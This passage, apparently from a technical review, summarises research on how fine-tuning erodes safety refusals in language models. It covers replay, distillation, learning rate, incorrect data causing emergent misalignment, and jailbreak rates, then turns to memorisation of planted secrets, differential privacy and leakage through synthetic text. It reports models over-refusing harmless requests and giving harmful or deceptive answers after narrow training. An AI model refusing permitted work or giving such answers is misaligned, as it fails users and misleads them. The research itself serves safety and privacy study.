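Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to their starting behavior, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate on these harmless requests started so high that it had little room to rise. On XSTest, a set of 250 other harmless requests, supervised replay raised Llama's refusal rate from 4.8% to 24.9%, while the rate after distillation was 4.5%.

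Training on the tasks alone made Llama much less likely to refuse harmless requests, but harmful answers became more than six times as common. A developer who tried only harmless requests would have thought the model had improved.

The researchers also calculated the interaction between the two methods, which is the difference that adding supervised replay makes with distillation minus the difference it makes without. For Mistral's harmful answers, this is

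$$(7.1 - 46.7) - (1.0 - 69.6) = 29.0$$

percentage points, and for Llama it is 33.6. Most of this was unavoidable. If the two effects had simply added up, Mistral's rate with both methods would have been 1.0 + 46.7 − 69.6 = −21.9%. Since a rate can't be negative, the interaction had to be at least 21.9 points. For Llama, the minimum was 32.2. The more informative result is the trade-off in Mistral. Adding distillation to supervised replay reduced refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 28.0% to 17.3%, but it raised harmful answers from 1.0% to 7.1%.

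The differences were larger than the variation between three random seeds in one task order. A control run with the same batches and number of updates as replay, but only the task loss, gave much the same results as ordinary task training, so the extra updates did not cause the differences. In a smaller check with Gemma 2 9B, supervised replay again reduced harmful answers and increased refusals of harmless requests, while distillation kept the model closer to the original.

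The balance of harmful and harmless requests in the safety examples also matters. With 250 of each, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 10.8 and 14.6 percentage points in the two task orders tested, while its rate of harmful answers rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points. The researchers kept the total at 500 examples, so the experiment can't show how many a developer needs.

Without safety examples, Llama's final rate of harmful answers ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible task orders. Training on science questions added 4.6 points to the rate when they came first, and 12.9 or 21.7 points when they came last. The effect of a dataset therefore depends partly on what the model has already trained on, and testing one task at a time will not show this.

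### How much incorrect data a model tolerates

Real datasets also contain mistakes. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers about coding, finance, health and law. They made 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct, used 6,000 examples in each training set and ran each experiment with three seeds. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in coding, where all were obvious.

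The study tested for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads a model to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. This is broader than losing refusals because it includes harmful answers to innocent questions, such as recommending a ruinous investment. An aligned model should also answer those questions, so the results can't be read as refusal rates.

Task performance became reliable once at least half of the training answers were correct. Broad misbehavior in the finance, health and legal models became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and incorrect code had no visible effect at any proportion. The paper is inconsistent about smaller proportions of incorrect data. Its results section describes the effects of 10–25% as insignificant, but its discussion section reports a tenfold increase in dangerous and misaligned output.

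The study also has no version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on correct answers. The point marked as 100% correct is the original model without fine-tuning. Some of the difference between that point and the others could therefore come from fine-tuning itself, so a threshold of 50% or 75% is only a rough guide.

### Learning rate and batch size

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings, rather than harmless data itself, cause much of the loss of safety. Their default run used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of eight examples on each of two processors. They varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation separately, and trained for more epochs when a setting slowed learning.

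Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, so it works much like a larger batch. With 16 examples per update, one epoch on Dolly's 14,400 examples takes 900 updates. Accumulating over four batches would reduce that to 225 updates, each based on 64 examples. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all reduced harmful answers in Kim's experiments, while scores on MT-Bench, which tests general ability, stayed similar.

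The researchers then chose the best combination of settings. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. An answer counts as harmful if a search found no typical refusal phrase in it.

| Training | Dolly: harmful answers (%) | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful answers (%) | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96 | 4.46 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.62 | 4.89 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
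| Moving average of weights | 2.70 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 5.38 |

Better settings cut harmful answers from 83 to 24 after training on Dolly and from 96 to 42 after training on Alpaca. They also reduced harmful answers in two other models trained on Dolly, from 63.5% to 13.3% for a Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a Phi model, both with three billion parameters. Because the best settings changed several things at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

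The improvement was smaller against jailbreaks. With the best settings, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 48.9% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 57.5% under the default settings. Its score on complex harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8, so gentler training may have weakened the model in a way that its MT-Bench score did not show.

The default run may also have been unusually damaging. Using phrase matching, Qi and colleagues measured 5.2% for the same model after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is lower than the 8.08% Kim got with the best settings. Differences in the lists of requests or phrases may explain the gap, but the comparison makes it harder to treat the default run's 18.46% as the normal result of careless training.

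Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no safety data. It keeps a moving average of the weights during training:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1 - \eta)\,\theta_t$$

The average starts from the original weights, and $\eta$ sets how much of the previous average remains after each step. On Dolly, an $\eta$ of 0.01 gave 10.19% harmful answers, 0.25 gave 2.70%, and 0.4 gave none but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29. The paper gives 0.1 as its main setting in one place and 0.25 in another.

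It isn't clear why this works so well. With $\eta$ at 0.25, the original weights make up only $0.25^{10}$, or about a millionth, of the average after ten steps, so by the end of training the average should be almost identical to the latest weights. If the software instead fed the average back into training, every step would be about 25% shorter, much like a modest cut in the learning rate. Neither reading of the formula seems to explain such a large improvement, so the remedy needs independent replication.

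The broader argument about distance from the original weights has more direct support. Kim's team found that models whose weights had moved further gave more harmful answers. They also added random noise to the original weights and found that refusals disappeared while general ability was still declining slowly. This fits the curvature explanation of lost refusals.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of the learning rate when they trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven tasks at rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate caused a larger loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. But it also usually gave better accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may choose the more damaging setting. Mistral, which started with the weakest refusals, lost a substantial amount of safety even at the lower rate.

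*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) tested fine-tuning on benign examples selected from Dolly for the damage they do to safety. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off above 0.00005. It was highest at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so increasing the batch size from a very small value may not reduce it at first. Harmfulness peaked with 50 to 100 of the selected examples and declined as the researchers added more, possibly because the added examples were less closely related to harmful behavior.

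Using LoRA does not remove the need to choose a suitable learning rate. In Kim's experiments, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Dolly was 3.72% with LoRA and 15.96% with full fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used LoRA, but Llama lost many of its refusals when they trained it on the tasks alone. Because LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at different learning rates, developers need to compare settings at similar task accuracy and test refusals each time.

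### Size of the effects and strength of the evidence

| Condition | Effect | Size | Models tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% openly harmful pairs | Far fewer refusals | Refusal rate of 4–6%, against 95–99% without them | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B | Strong for direction, since 2023 tests on other models agree |
| Ten examples of total obedience | Fewer refusals | 45.8% of harmful requests not refused | Llama-2 7B | Moderate; the effect depends on training settings |
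| 10% safety data written by the model | Fewer harmful answers | 0.5 to 31.9 points lower | OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral | Moderate; three runs each, by one team |
| 10% unselected public safety data | Mixed | 32.7 points lower to 25.8 higher | The same four | Moderate; a second team also found inconsistent results |
| Supervised replay | Fewer harmful answers, more refusals of harmless requests | Harmful answers 37 to 69 points lower than with tasks only | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B; smaller effect in Gemma 2 9B | Moderate to strong at this size |
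| Mostly incorrect answers | More broad misbehavior | Noticeable above about 75% incorrect, except in coding | GPT-4o | Weak; contradictory claims and no fully correct training set |
| Higher learning rate | Greater loss of safety | No reliable single figure | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Strong for direction, weak for size |
| Best combination of settings | Fewer harmful answers | 10 to 50 points lower than with default settings | Llama-2 7B, Qwen 3B, Phi 3B | Moderate; one team, with several settings changed together |

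## How a model learns a secret during fine-tuning

In canary experiments at OpenAI, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model's recall of a secret depended partly on how often the secret occurred in the training data, but more on whether the training prompt already contained it. Models that could copy a secret code from the prompt had almost no recall of it afterwards, even after hundreds of repetitions, while models that had to write the code when it was not in the prompt could often recall it after 16 or 32.

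### The email task

In the main experiment, models learned to turn rough emails into formal ones. The researchers made four copies of each of 16,544 synthetic pairs of rough and polished emails, then shuffled them into 66,176 training rows. One pass through the rows took 1,034 steps, with 64 rows per step. They trained four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a constant learning rate for each model and three random seeds.

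They also planted 64 main canaries. Each was an email with an invented sender and a random four-digit code, and the polished version ended with the sender's name, address and code. A canary that appeared 16 times took the place of 16 ordinary rows, so every run had the same length.

To test recall after training, the researchers removed the code from the prompt and checked whether the model wrote the right code at temperature 0. They also measured the code's exposure, which is at most 13.29 bits for four digits and about 1 bit by chance.

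### Copying or storing

The response contained the code in every version of the experiment, and only the prompt changed. In two versions, the prompt contained the code in a disguised form. One prompt had the code as a binary number. For the other, each digit was added to the one before it, and the last digit of the sum was replaced with the name of a fruit. The table shows the results when each canary appeared 64 times.

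| Code in the training prompt | How 2893 would look | Codes recovered without it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 2,8,9,3 | 0 of 64 | Near chance |
| Binary | 00101101001101 | 0 of 64 | In between |
| Fruit names | cherry apple kiwi cherry | 0 of 64 | In between |
| Redacted | [redacted] | 64 of 64 | Highest |

The recovery figures were the same for all four model sizes and all three seeds.

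The size of the loss may explain why a model learns a code more readily when it is redacted from the prompt than when the model can copy it. Before any fine-tuning, the two Qwen models that the researchers checked could already copy four-digit codes from a prompt into the required format. If a model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999, the whole code adds only 0.004 to the loss, so training has almost nothing to correct. If the code is redacted, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned can do no better than give each digit a probability of 0.1, which adds $4 \ln 10 = 9.2$ to the loss. The model can reduce that only by linking the code to something else in the prompt, such as the sender's name.

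The substitution test also pointed to copying, because models trained on visible codes wrote the new code every time.

A company that removes personal data from its prompts but misses the same data in the responses could therefore increase memorisation, because the model could no longer copy the data from the prompt and could reproduce it only by memorising it.

### What the disguised codes left in the weights

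In principle, a model could work out a code from its disguised form, but neither of the models checked could do this before training. A model could lower the loss by learning the conversion rule or by memorising which code belonged with which string of bits or fruit names.

The models seem to have mostly memorized which code each disguised version stood for, rather than learned to decode it. After each code had appeared 64 times in training, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B wrote all 64 training codes correctly when the prompt contained them disguised in binary or as fruit names. When the researchers moved a disguised code into another canary's email, the models still wrote the code it stood for in at least 53 of 64 cases. But with 256 new codes, they got none right in binary and only four or five right in fruit names. They could write most or all of the same 256 codes when the prompt showed plain digits,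 so the format was not the problem.

The models had learned part of the rule. They usually got the first digit of a new code right, but their accuracy on the last digit was only 10% to 18%, at or a little above chance. These tests used one seed per condition.

The models had stored the disguised codes even where the table shows zeros, but the sender's name alone was mostly not enough to retrieve them. A test that doesn't show the model the disguised code will miss this kind of memory.

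### The same contrast in useful tasks

Qwen3 models could rewrite emails fairly well without training, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tasks where fine-tuning clearly helped. On Banking77, which involves classifying customers' questions, fine-tuning without canaries raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 56.1% to 93.1%. On TAT-QA, Qwen models answered questions about financial reports, and the largest improved from 21.8% to 70.4%. In a third task, models learned to find buttons and other items in screenshots. The canaries for this task were longer codes of letters and digits, and the researchers ranked each one against 19,999 others, so the maximum exposure was 14.29 bits.

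| Task and model | Median exposure, visible codes | Median exposure, redacted codes |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | Maximum by 16 appearances |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3 14B | 0.87 after 512 | Maximum by 32 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.39 after 128 | Maximum by 4 |

At 128 appearances, canaries made up 46% of the screenshot training set, and the model still had almost no memory of the visible codes.

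Small changes to a visible code can weaken this protection. In the screenshot task, the researchers reversed the order of the characters, shifted each character along the alphabet or the digits, or did both. After four appearances, reversal alone left median exposure below 2 bits, while reversing eight characters and shifting each by four places raised it to 8.76 bits. Exposure generally rose with the complexity of the change, perhaps because the model could no longer simply copy the answer. Real examples often fall between these extremes, as when a response reformats a date or combines two account details.

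### Repetition

Recall of redacted codes rises steeply with repetition. In the email task, Qwen3 1.7B's median exposure was about 4 bits after eight appearances and reached the maximum by 16. In Banking77, it was 3.95 bits after four appearances, 8.90 after eight and 13.29 after 16.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured extraction directly by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary training examples. In each planted example, the prompt contained the text that came before the address or number, and the response contained only the address or number, so the model could not copy it from the prompt. The researchers put 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 copies of each in the training set and fine-tuned four models of one or two billion parameters with LoRA. Training ran for three epochs, so an item with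 ten copies could appear up to 30 times.

With ten copies, Gemma-2 2B gave the correct address or number for 88.1% of the canaries and Llama 3.2 1B for 64.4%. Gemma-3 1B gave almost none with ten copies, but reached 7.7% with 20 and 61.7% with 50. VaultGemma 1B, which Google pretrained with a formal privacy guarantee, reached 45.8% with 50. The guarantee may not explain the lower figure, because it covers only the pretraining data and because Gemma-3 1B, which has no such guarantee, leaked nearly as slowly.

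In these runs, each number of copies was tested on a different set of secrets, and some sets might have been easier to learn. Noor and colleagues therefore trained Gemma-2 on the same 50 secrets with different numbers of copies. Average extraction was zero with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50.

Exposure only moderately predicted which secrets the models would output. In pairs of one extracted and one unextracted canary, the extracted canary had the higher exposure 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

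### Placement and the learning rate

When a secret appears in training can matter as much as how many times it appears. In the email task, when Schwarzschild's team moved the eight appearances of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last fifth, median exposure for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. After examples near the end, little training remains that could overwrite what the model has learned from them.

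That holds when the learning rate stays constant. Many developers use a cosine schedule, in which the rate starts high and falls towards zero along a smooth curve. The table compares the two schedules in Banking77, again with eight appearances. The average rates for the cosine schedule are calculated from a curve that falls to zero, and all rates are in millionths.

| Position of the canaries | Constant rate | Median exposure | Average cosine rate | Median exposure |
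|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 2.5 | 3.68 | 4.8 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 2.5 | 8.74 | 2.5 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 2.5 | 13.29 | 0.2 | 1.32 |

In the middle of training, the cosine and constant schedules have the same learning rate, and canaries seen then end with nearly the same exposure. Under the cosine schedule, early canaries are trained at almost twice the constant rate and end with higher exposure, while late ones are trained at less than a tenth of it and are barely memorized. This fits the idea that a secret's exposure depends on how far the weights move when the model trains on it and on how much training follows.

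Comparing the two schedules doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because their peaks differ and the models had different histories by the middle of training. The screenshot experiments, however, used the same peak and warm-up for both schedules. In all four models and with every seed, placing the secret later in training raised its exposure under the constant rate and lowered it under the cosine schedule. The weights could still move by different total amounts under the two schedules.

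Median exposure was higher when a screenshot canary's two appearances were 125 updates apart rather than 16, even when the second appearance came at about the same point in training.

### Other secrets in the same run

A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the training set. In one email run, some canaries appeared twice in Qwen3 1.7B's training data and others appeared 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Those that appeared twice had exposures well above chance. When the researchers trained the model again with every canary appearing exactly twice, exposure was at chance, so the first result doesn't show that two appearances alone are enough for a detectable memory.

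The useful tasks gave similar results.

| Task and model | Appearances | Median exposure without more frequent canaries | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA, Qwen3 14B | 4 | 1.07 | 13.29 |
| Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 3.95 | 13.29 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1 | 4.11 | 6.99 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2 | 9.97 | 14.29 |

The mixed runs also contained far more canary rows in total (1,856 instead of 256 for Banking77), so the difference might come from the extra rows rather than from the presence of frequently repeated secrets.

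Two further tests narrow down the cause. In the first, Qwen3 4B was trained on 64 main canaries, each shown eight times, with the last appearance about 95% of the way through training. The researchers added a second group of 64, also shown eight times each, and changed only its timing. When the second group finished just before the main one instead of just after it, exposure rose for 86% of the main canaries, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. Both runs had the same total number of canary rows, so that total can't explain the difference.

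The second test replaced the added group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure for the main canaries was 1.16 bits, compared with 7.21 when the added canaries were repeated and 1.91 with no added canaries. Seeing the format 512 times was evidently not enough to raise exposure. Perhaps the model learns from repeated canaries that a sender's name predicts a code, which makes the next pairing easier to learn, but learns from canaries that never recur only that the codes are unpredictable. The researchers did not establish the mechanism, and this test used a single seed.

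These interactions make it hard to say how many copies of a secret are safe. Planting canaries at many different frequencies in one run is an efficient test, but it may lead a developer to overestimate the risk to a secret that appears twice in ordinary data. A real dataset full of repeated account numbers could produce the same effect without any canaries.

### Personal data found only in prompts

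Personal data in prompts is less safe than the contrast between visible and redacted codes seems to suggest, according to Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on tasks whose prompts contained names that were absent from the expected responses. One task used 26,306 German hospital discharge reports, with the follow-up plan as the response.

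To test recall, they gave a model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a training report and checked whether it continued with the right name. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter. The table shows how many names the model got right in the easier version, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
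| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The "before" column serves as a baseline, because these reports were private and the original models had presumably never seen them. Some names were probably common enough to guess or had already occurred in the 50 tokens. Fine-tuning raised the count in four of these six models and lowered it in the two largest. The smallest Llama's count rose a lot, but it produced 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models gave the names higher probabilities, but that could partly be because they had learned how such reports are written.

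Whether the results conflict with those from OpenAI depends on what the loss covered. If it covered the prompts as well as the responses, the model was trained to predict each name from the text before it. That is much closer to the redacted-code experiment, and some memorisation would be expected. If the loss covered only the responses, as is usual, any recall would have to be a side effect of learning to write follow-up plans.

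The tests also differ in that a surname is often much easier to guess than a random code, so a correct surname is weaker evidence of memorisation. For both reasons, the hospital results are not strong evidence against the copying explanation, but they are a good reason to check which tokens the loss includes before treating prompts as safe.

Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency explained only about 24% of the variation in how often the models produced it. This is compatible with the strong effect of repetition on canaries, because planted secrets occur in similar contexts and differ mainly in the number of copies. In hospital reports, some of the most frequent names appeared in page headers, where they were irrelevant to the task. The models memorised those names only when the learning rate was about ten times higher.

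### The choice of canary

Some planted secrets are easier to memorise than others. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made each canary by adding a single secret token to the end of ordinary text, then tested whether they could tell from a model's loss which canaries it had trained on. With the test set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen canaries, it detected 4.2% of a small Qwen2.5 model's training canaries when the secrets were random tokens, 15.0% with the rarest tokens in the dataset and 49.6% with new tokens that occurred nowhere else.

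Developers who plant only random tokens may therefore conclude that their model memorises very little. New tokens are useful for finding the worst case, but customer records don't contain them, so the 49.6% figure is weak evidence about data such as phone numbers. The test also measures whether a model's loss reveals that it trained on a record, and the model may still be unable to reproduce that record.

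Detection was much easier when the loss covered only the secret. For GPT-2 XL and random tokens, the detection rate was 42.0% with that loss and 1.0% when the loss also covered the ordinary text before the secret. Some of the gap comes from the measurement, because the detection score in the second case included the loss on the ordinary text, which added noise.

In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) used canaries that look like the data a security team would want to protect. They planted 20 network addresses and device names, ten times each, among 3,000 synthetic records of software vulnerabilities. In three of four models, realistic identifiers had higher exposure than addresses from ranges reserved for technical manuals. This may still fit Panda's result that unusual secrets are easier to detect, because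 a realistic device name can be an unusual sequence of tokens, while the reserved addresses are common in public documentation.

### Epochs and model size

There is little good evidence on the separate effects of epochs and model size. Adding epochs increases the number of times the model trains on each secret and the total number of updates, and often changes the learning-rate schedule. A useful experiment would compare training on three copies of a record for one epoch with training on one copy for three epochs. The spacing results suggest that the outcomes might differ, but those results come from a single pass over the data.

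Kapelinski and Kreutz came close to separating the effect of the number of updates from the effect of how many times the model sees a secret. Their ordinary training ran for about 2,400 updates with batches of four. Another version ran for about 300 updates with batches of 32 and weights compressed to four bits, and its average exposure was about two bits lower. Stopping the ordinary training after 300 updates lowered average exposure by about the same amount, so they attributed the drop to having fewer updates.

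However, stopping early also reduced the average number of viewings per canary from 30 to about four. The run with larger batches kept all 30 viewings, but each canary made up only 1/32 of a batch instead of 1/4. Summed over all its viewings, a canary's share comes to about 0.94 of a batch in both cases, compared with 7.5 in the full ordinary run. The exposures may be similar because each canary had a similar total influence on the weights. If so, neither the number of updates nor the number of viewings is a sufficient measure by itself.

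Panda and colleagues found that detection of random canaries rose with model size, from 4.4% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 25.4% and 42.8% in two larger ones. In the Pythia family, it rose from 1.2% to 41.8% and then stopped rising. The OpenAI experiments used different learning rates for different sizes, so they can't isolate the effect of size. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, but their one-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma-3 models leaked at very different frequencies, so size alone evidently does not determine the risk.

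Szep's models produced the same total number of names when the LoRA rank, and so the number of trainable weights, was eight times higher, but the names were more varied. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that models with higher LoRA ranks memorised the less predictable canaries best.

### Removing duplicates and identifiers

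Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Noor's same-canary test gives a rough idea of how much this could help, since Gemma-2 reproduced 90% of the secrets that had ten copies and none of those with one. The interaction experiments suggest that removing other repeated secrets could also help.

Ordinary deduplication compares whole documents or long passages, so if ten different letters contain the same phone number, it will keep all ten. Removing the repeats requires searching for the number itself, and the model will still see the remaining copy once per epoch. The median exposure of 4.11 bits after a single appearance in a screenshot shows that even one copy can leave a trace.

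Kapelinski and Kreutz took a more direct approach, replacing each identifier with a meaningless label before training. They used a secret key so that the same identifier always got the same label. The models showed no clear memory of the labels, whose exposure stayed between 0.88 and 1.63 bits. The replacement covered only the structured fields, so an identifier in a free-text description could have remained in the training data.

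### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one example, $M$ the training procedure and $S$ any set of possible results. Then $M$ is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ allows a small chance that the protection fails. At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient for every example, shortens any gradient above a fixed length (clipping), and adds random noise to their sum before updating the weights. Clipping limits the influence of an unusual example, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

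Suppose a four-digit code appears in one training example, and a model trained without that example would produce the code with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 5$, ignoring $\delta$, training on the example can multiply this probability by at most $e^5$, or about 148, which raises it to at most 1.5%. If the code appears in two examples, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts how likely the model is to produce the code. The guarantee protects single examples, so it works best after deduplication.

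In practice, DP-SGD can protect secrets well beyond its guarantee. Noor and colleagues used it with an $\varepsilon$ of 5 and extracted none of their canaries in 9,600 tests across four models, even those with 50 copies. Clipping without noise was unreliable. For Llama, it reduced extraction at ten copies from 64.4% to almost zero, but all secrets with 50 copies still leaked. For Gemma-3, extraction at 50 copies was higher with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%).

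The models also learned their tasks less well with DP-SGD. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy was 47.4% with DP-SGD and 80.7% with clipping alone. VaultGemma's fell from 63.9% to 32.4%, about the rate of guessing among the three answers. Some of the protection may therefore come from the models learning less overall. Szep and colleagues found DP-SGD unstable in training. Methods applied after fine-tuning, such as training a model to prefer text with the names masked, gave more consistent results.

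Kapelinski and Kreutz found no significant benefit from adding DP-SGD to training with larger batches. The table gives the average exposures they measured, out of a maximum of 6.66 bits. The models in the last column were trained on labels instead of the original identifiers.

| Model | Ordinary training | Larger batches | Larger batches and DP-SGD ($\varepsilon = 8$) | Identifiers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
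| Gemma 3 1B | 3.49 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.48 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.98 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 2.16 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The original identifiers had an exposure of 2.60 bits in Qwen even when the training fields no longer contained them, probably because Qwen already assigned them a higher probability than the alternatives. Qwen's baseline is therefore well above 1 bit, and training with larger batches had already brought exposure close to that baseline. DP-SGD had little memorisation left to remove, except perhaps in Llama. Noor's models trained for about 3,900 updates instead of 300 and leaked heavily without noise, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

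## Whether synthetic text carries secrets from one model to the next

A private detail in a clinic's records can reach a stranger through synthetic letters only if a model trained on the records writes it into the letters, a second model learns it from them, and the second model then produces it when prompted. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivCode++* that exact secrets can pass through all three steps, but only a few did, mostly when the private data contained 100 copies of each. Other researchers have looked for less direct leaks, mainly by testing whether synthetic text reveals which records the first model was trained on.

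### Telling which records a model trained on

A membership inference test takes a record that the tester already has and estimates whether a model trained on it. The test gives each record a score, and a higher score means that training on it is more likely. The usual summary of its accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. It has a simpler meaning too. Pick one record that was in the training data and one that was not. If $s$ is the score, then, leaving ties aside,

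$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{out}})\big]$$

An AUC of 0.74 means the test ranks a random positive example above a random negative one about three times in four, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Detecting membership doesn't recover a secret, because the tester needs the complete record to begin with. Someone who already has a patient's letter might learn that it came from a particular clinic's records, which could be sensitive in itself, but they would not learn a phone number they didn't already have.

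Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, ran such a test on synthetic text alone. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news articles, then used the fine-tuned model to generate the same number of artificial ones. For each experiment, they prepared 1,000 canaries and put about half of them in the training data, 12 times each. Some canaries were real sentences held back from the dataset. Others were unusual passages that the original Mistral model had generated.

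Their best test counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word $w_j$ follows word $w_{j-1}$ as

$$p(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{C(w_{j-1}, w_j) + 1}{C(w_{j-1}) + V}$$

where $C$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs and $V$ is the number of different words. Multiplying these probabilities along a canary shows how well it fits the synthetic text. Some sentences would fit any collection of film reviews, so the researchers divided the result by its average for text from four comparison models, each of which had trained on a different selection of the canaries. Building those models requires the private dataset itself. The results therefore describe a very well-informed tester, not a typical outsider.

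| Data and type of canary | AUC with access to the model | AUC from synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, real sentences | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews, unusual text | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News, real sentences | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| News, unusual text | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The synthetic text clearly leaks information about the training data, but the test identifies few individual canaries from it. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen canaries, the test found 10.4% of the real film-review sentences in the training data and 5.0% of the real news sentences. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary needs 8 to 16 times as many copies in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

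The synthetic text also contained hardly any long copied passages. In one film-review experiment, where the membership test reached an AUC of 0.760, each canary had 50 words and so 49 pairs of neighbouring words. On average, 29.6 of those pairs occurred somewhere in the synthetic text if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it had not. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 either way. A test can evidently detect membership fairly well from small shifts in word frequency, even when the text contains nothing a reader would recognise as a leak.

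### Why well-memorised canaries leave little trace

In the table, unusual canaries are easier to detect than real sentences when the tester has the model, and harder when the tester has only the text. A model can memorise a strange passage very well and still have almost no occasion to write it. If it generates $N$ texts from a prompt, the expected number that begin with a given canary is

$$N \times p(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening}, \text{prompt})$$

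Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 50,000 film reviews. If the opening of a canary has a probability of one in a million, it should appear 0.05 times on average, so even perfect recall of the rest would rarely produce a copy. If the opening has a probability of one in a thousand, it should appear 50 times on average, and a 10% chance of continuing with the canary would give five copies. The sampling method used by Meeus and colleagues makes strange openings even rarer. At each step, they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so a very unlikely first word might never be chosen.

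The measurements fit this account. As canaries became less predictable, detection from the model kept improving, while detection from the synthetic text improved at first and then fell towards chance.

They then built canaries with a familiar opening, taken from a real record, and an unpredictable ending. They kept the overall perplexity the same, so a longer familiar opening came with a stranger ending. For film reviews, the AUC rose from 0.673 with no familiar opening to 0.760 when the first 30 of 50 words were familiar, compared with 0.741 for entirely real sentences. The news results were less regular, with AUCs of 0.692 with no familiar opening, 0.646 with 10 familiar words, 0.716 with 20 and 0.676 for real text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the mixed canaries were not the easiest to detect in either dataset. Familiar openings plausibly make canaries easier to detect, but the evidence is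 modest.

The combination of a common opening and an unpredictable ending matters because many real secrets have it. A letter might say "You can reach me on" and then give a phone number. The opening is common enough for a model to write without being given it, while the number is hard enough to predict that the model would have to memorise it in training.

### A second model trained on synthetic emails

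Meeus and colleagues trained other models on their synthetic text, but only to check that it was useful. A classifier trained on the synthetic film reviews was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.3% for one trained on the real reviews. Mitchell and colleagues, at Google, tested the model trained on synthetic text for traces of the private data.

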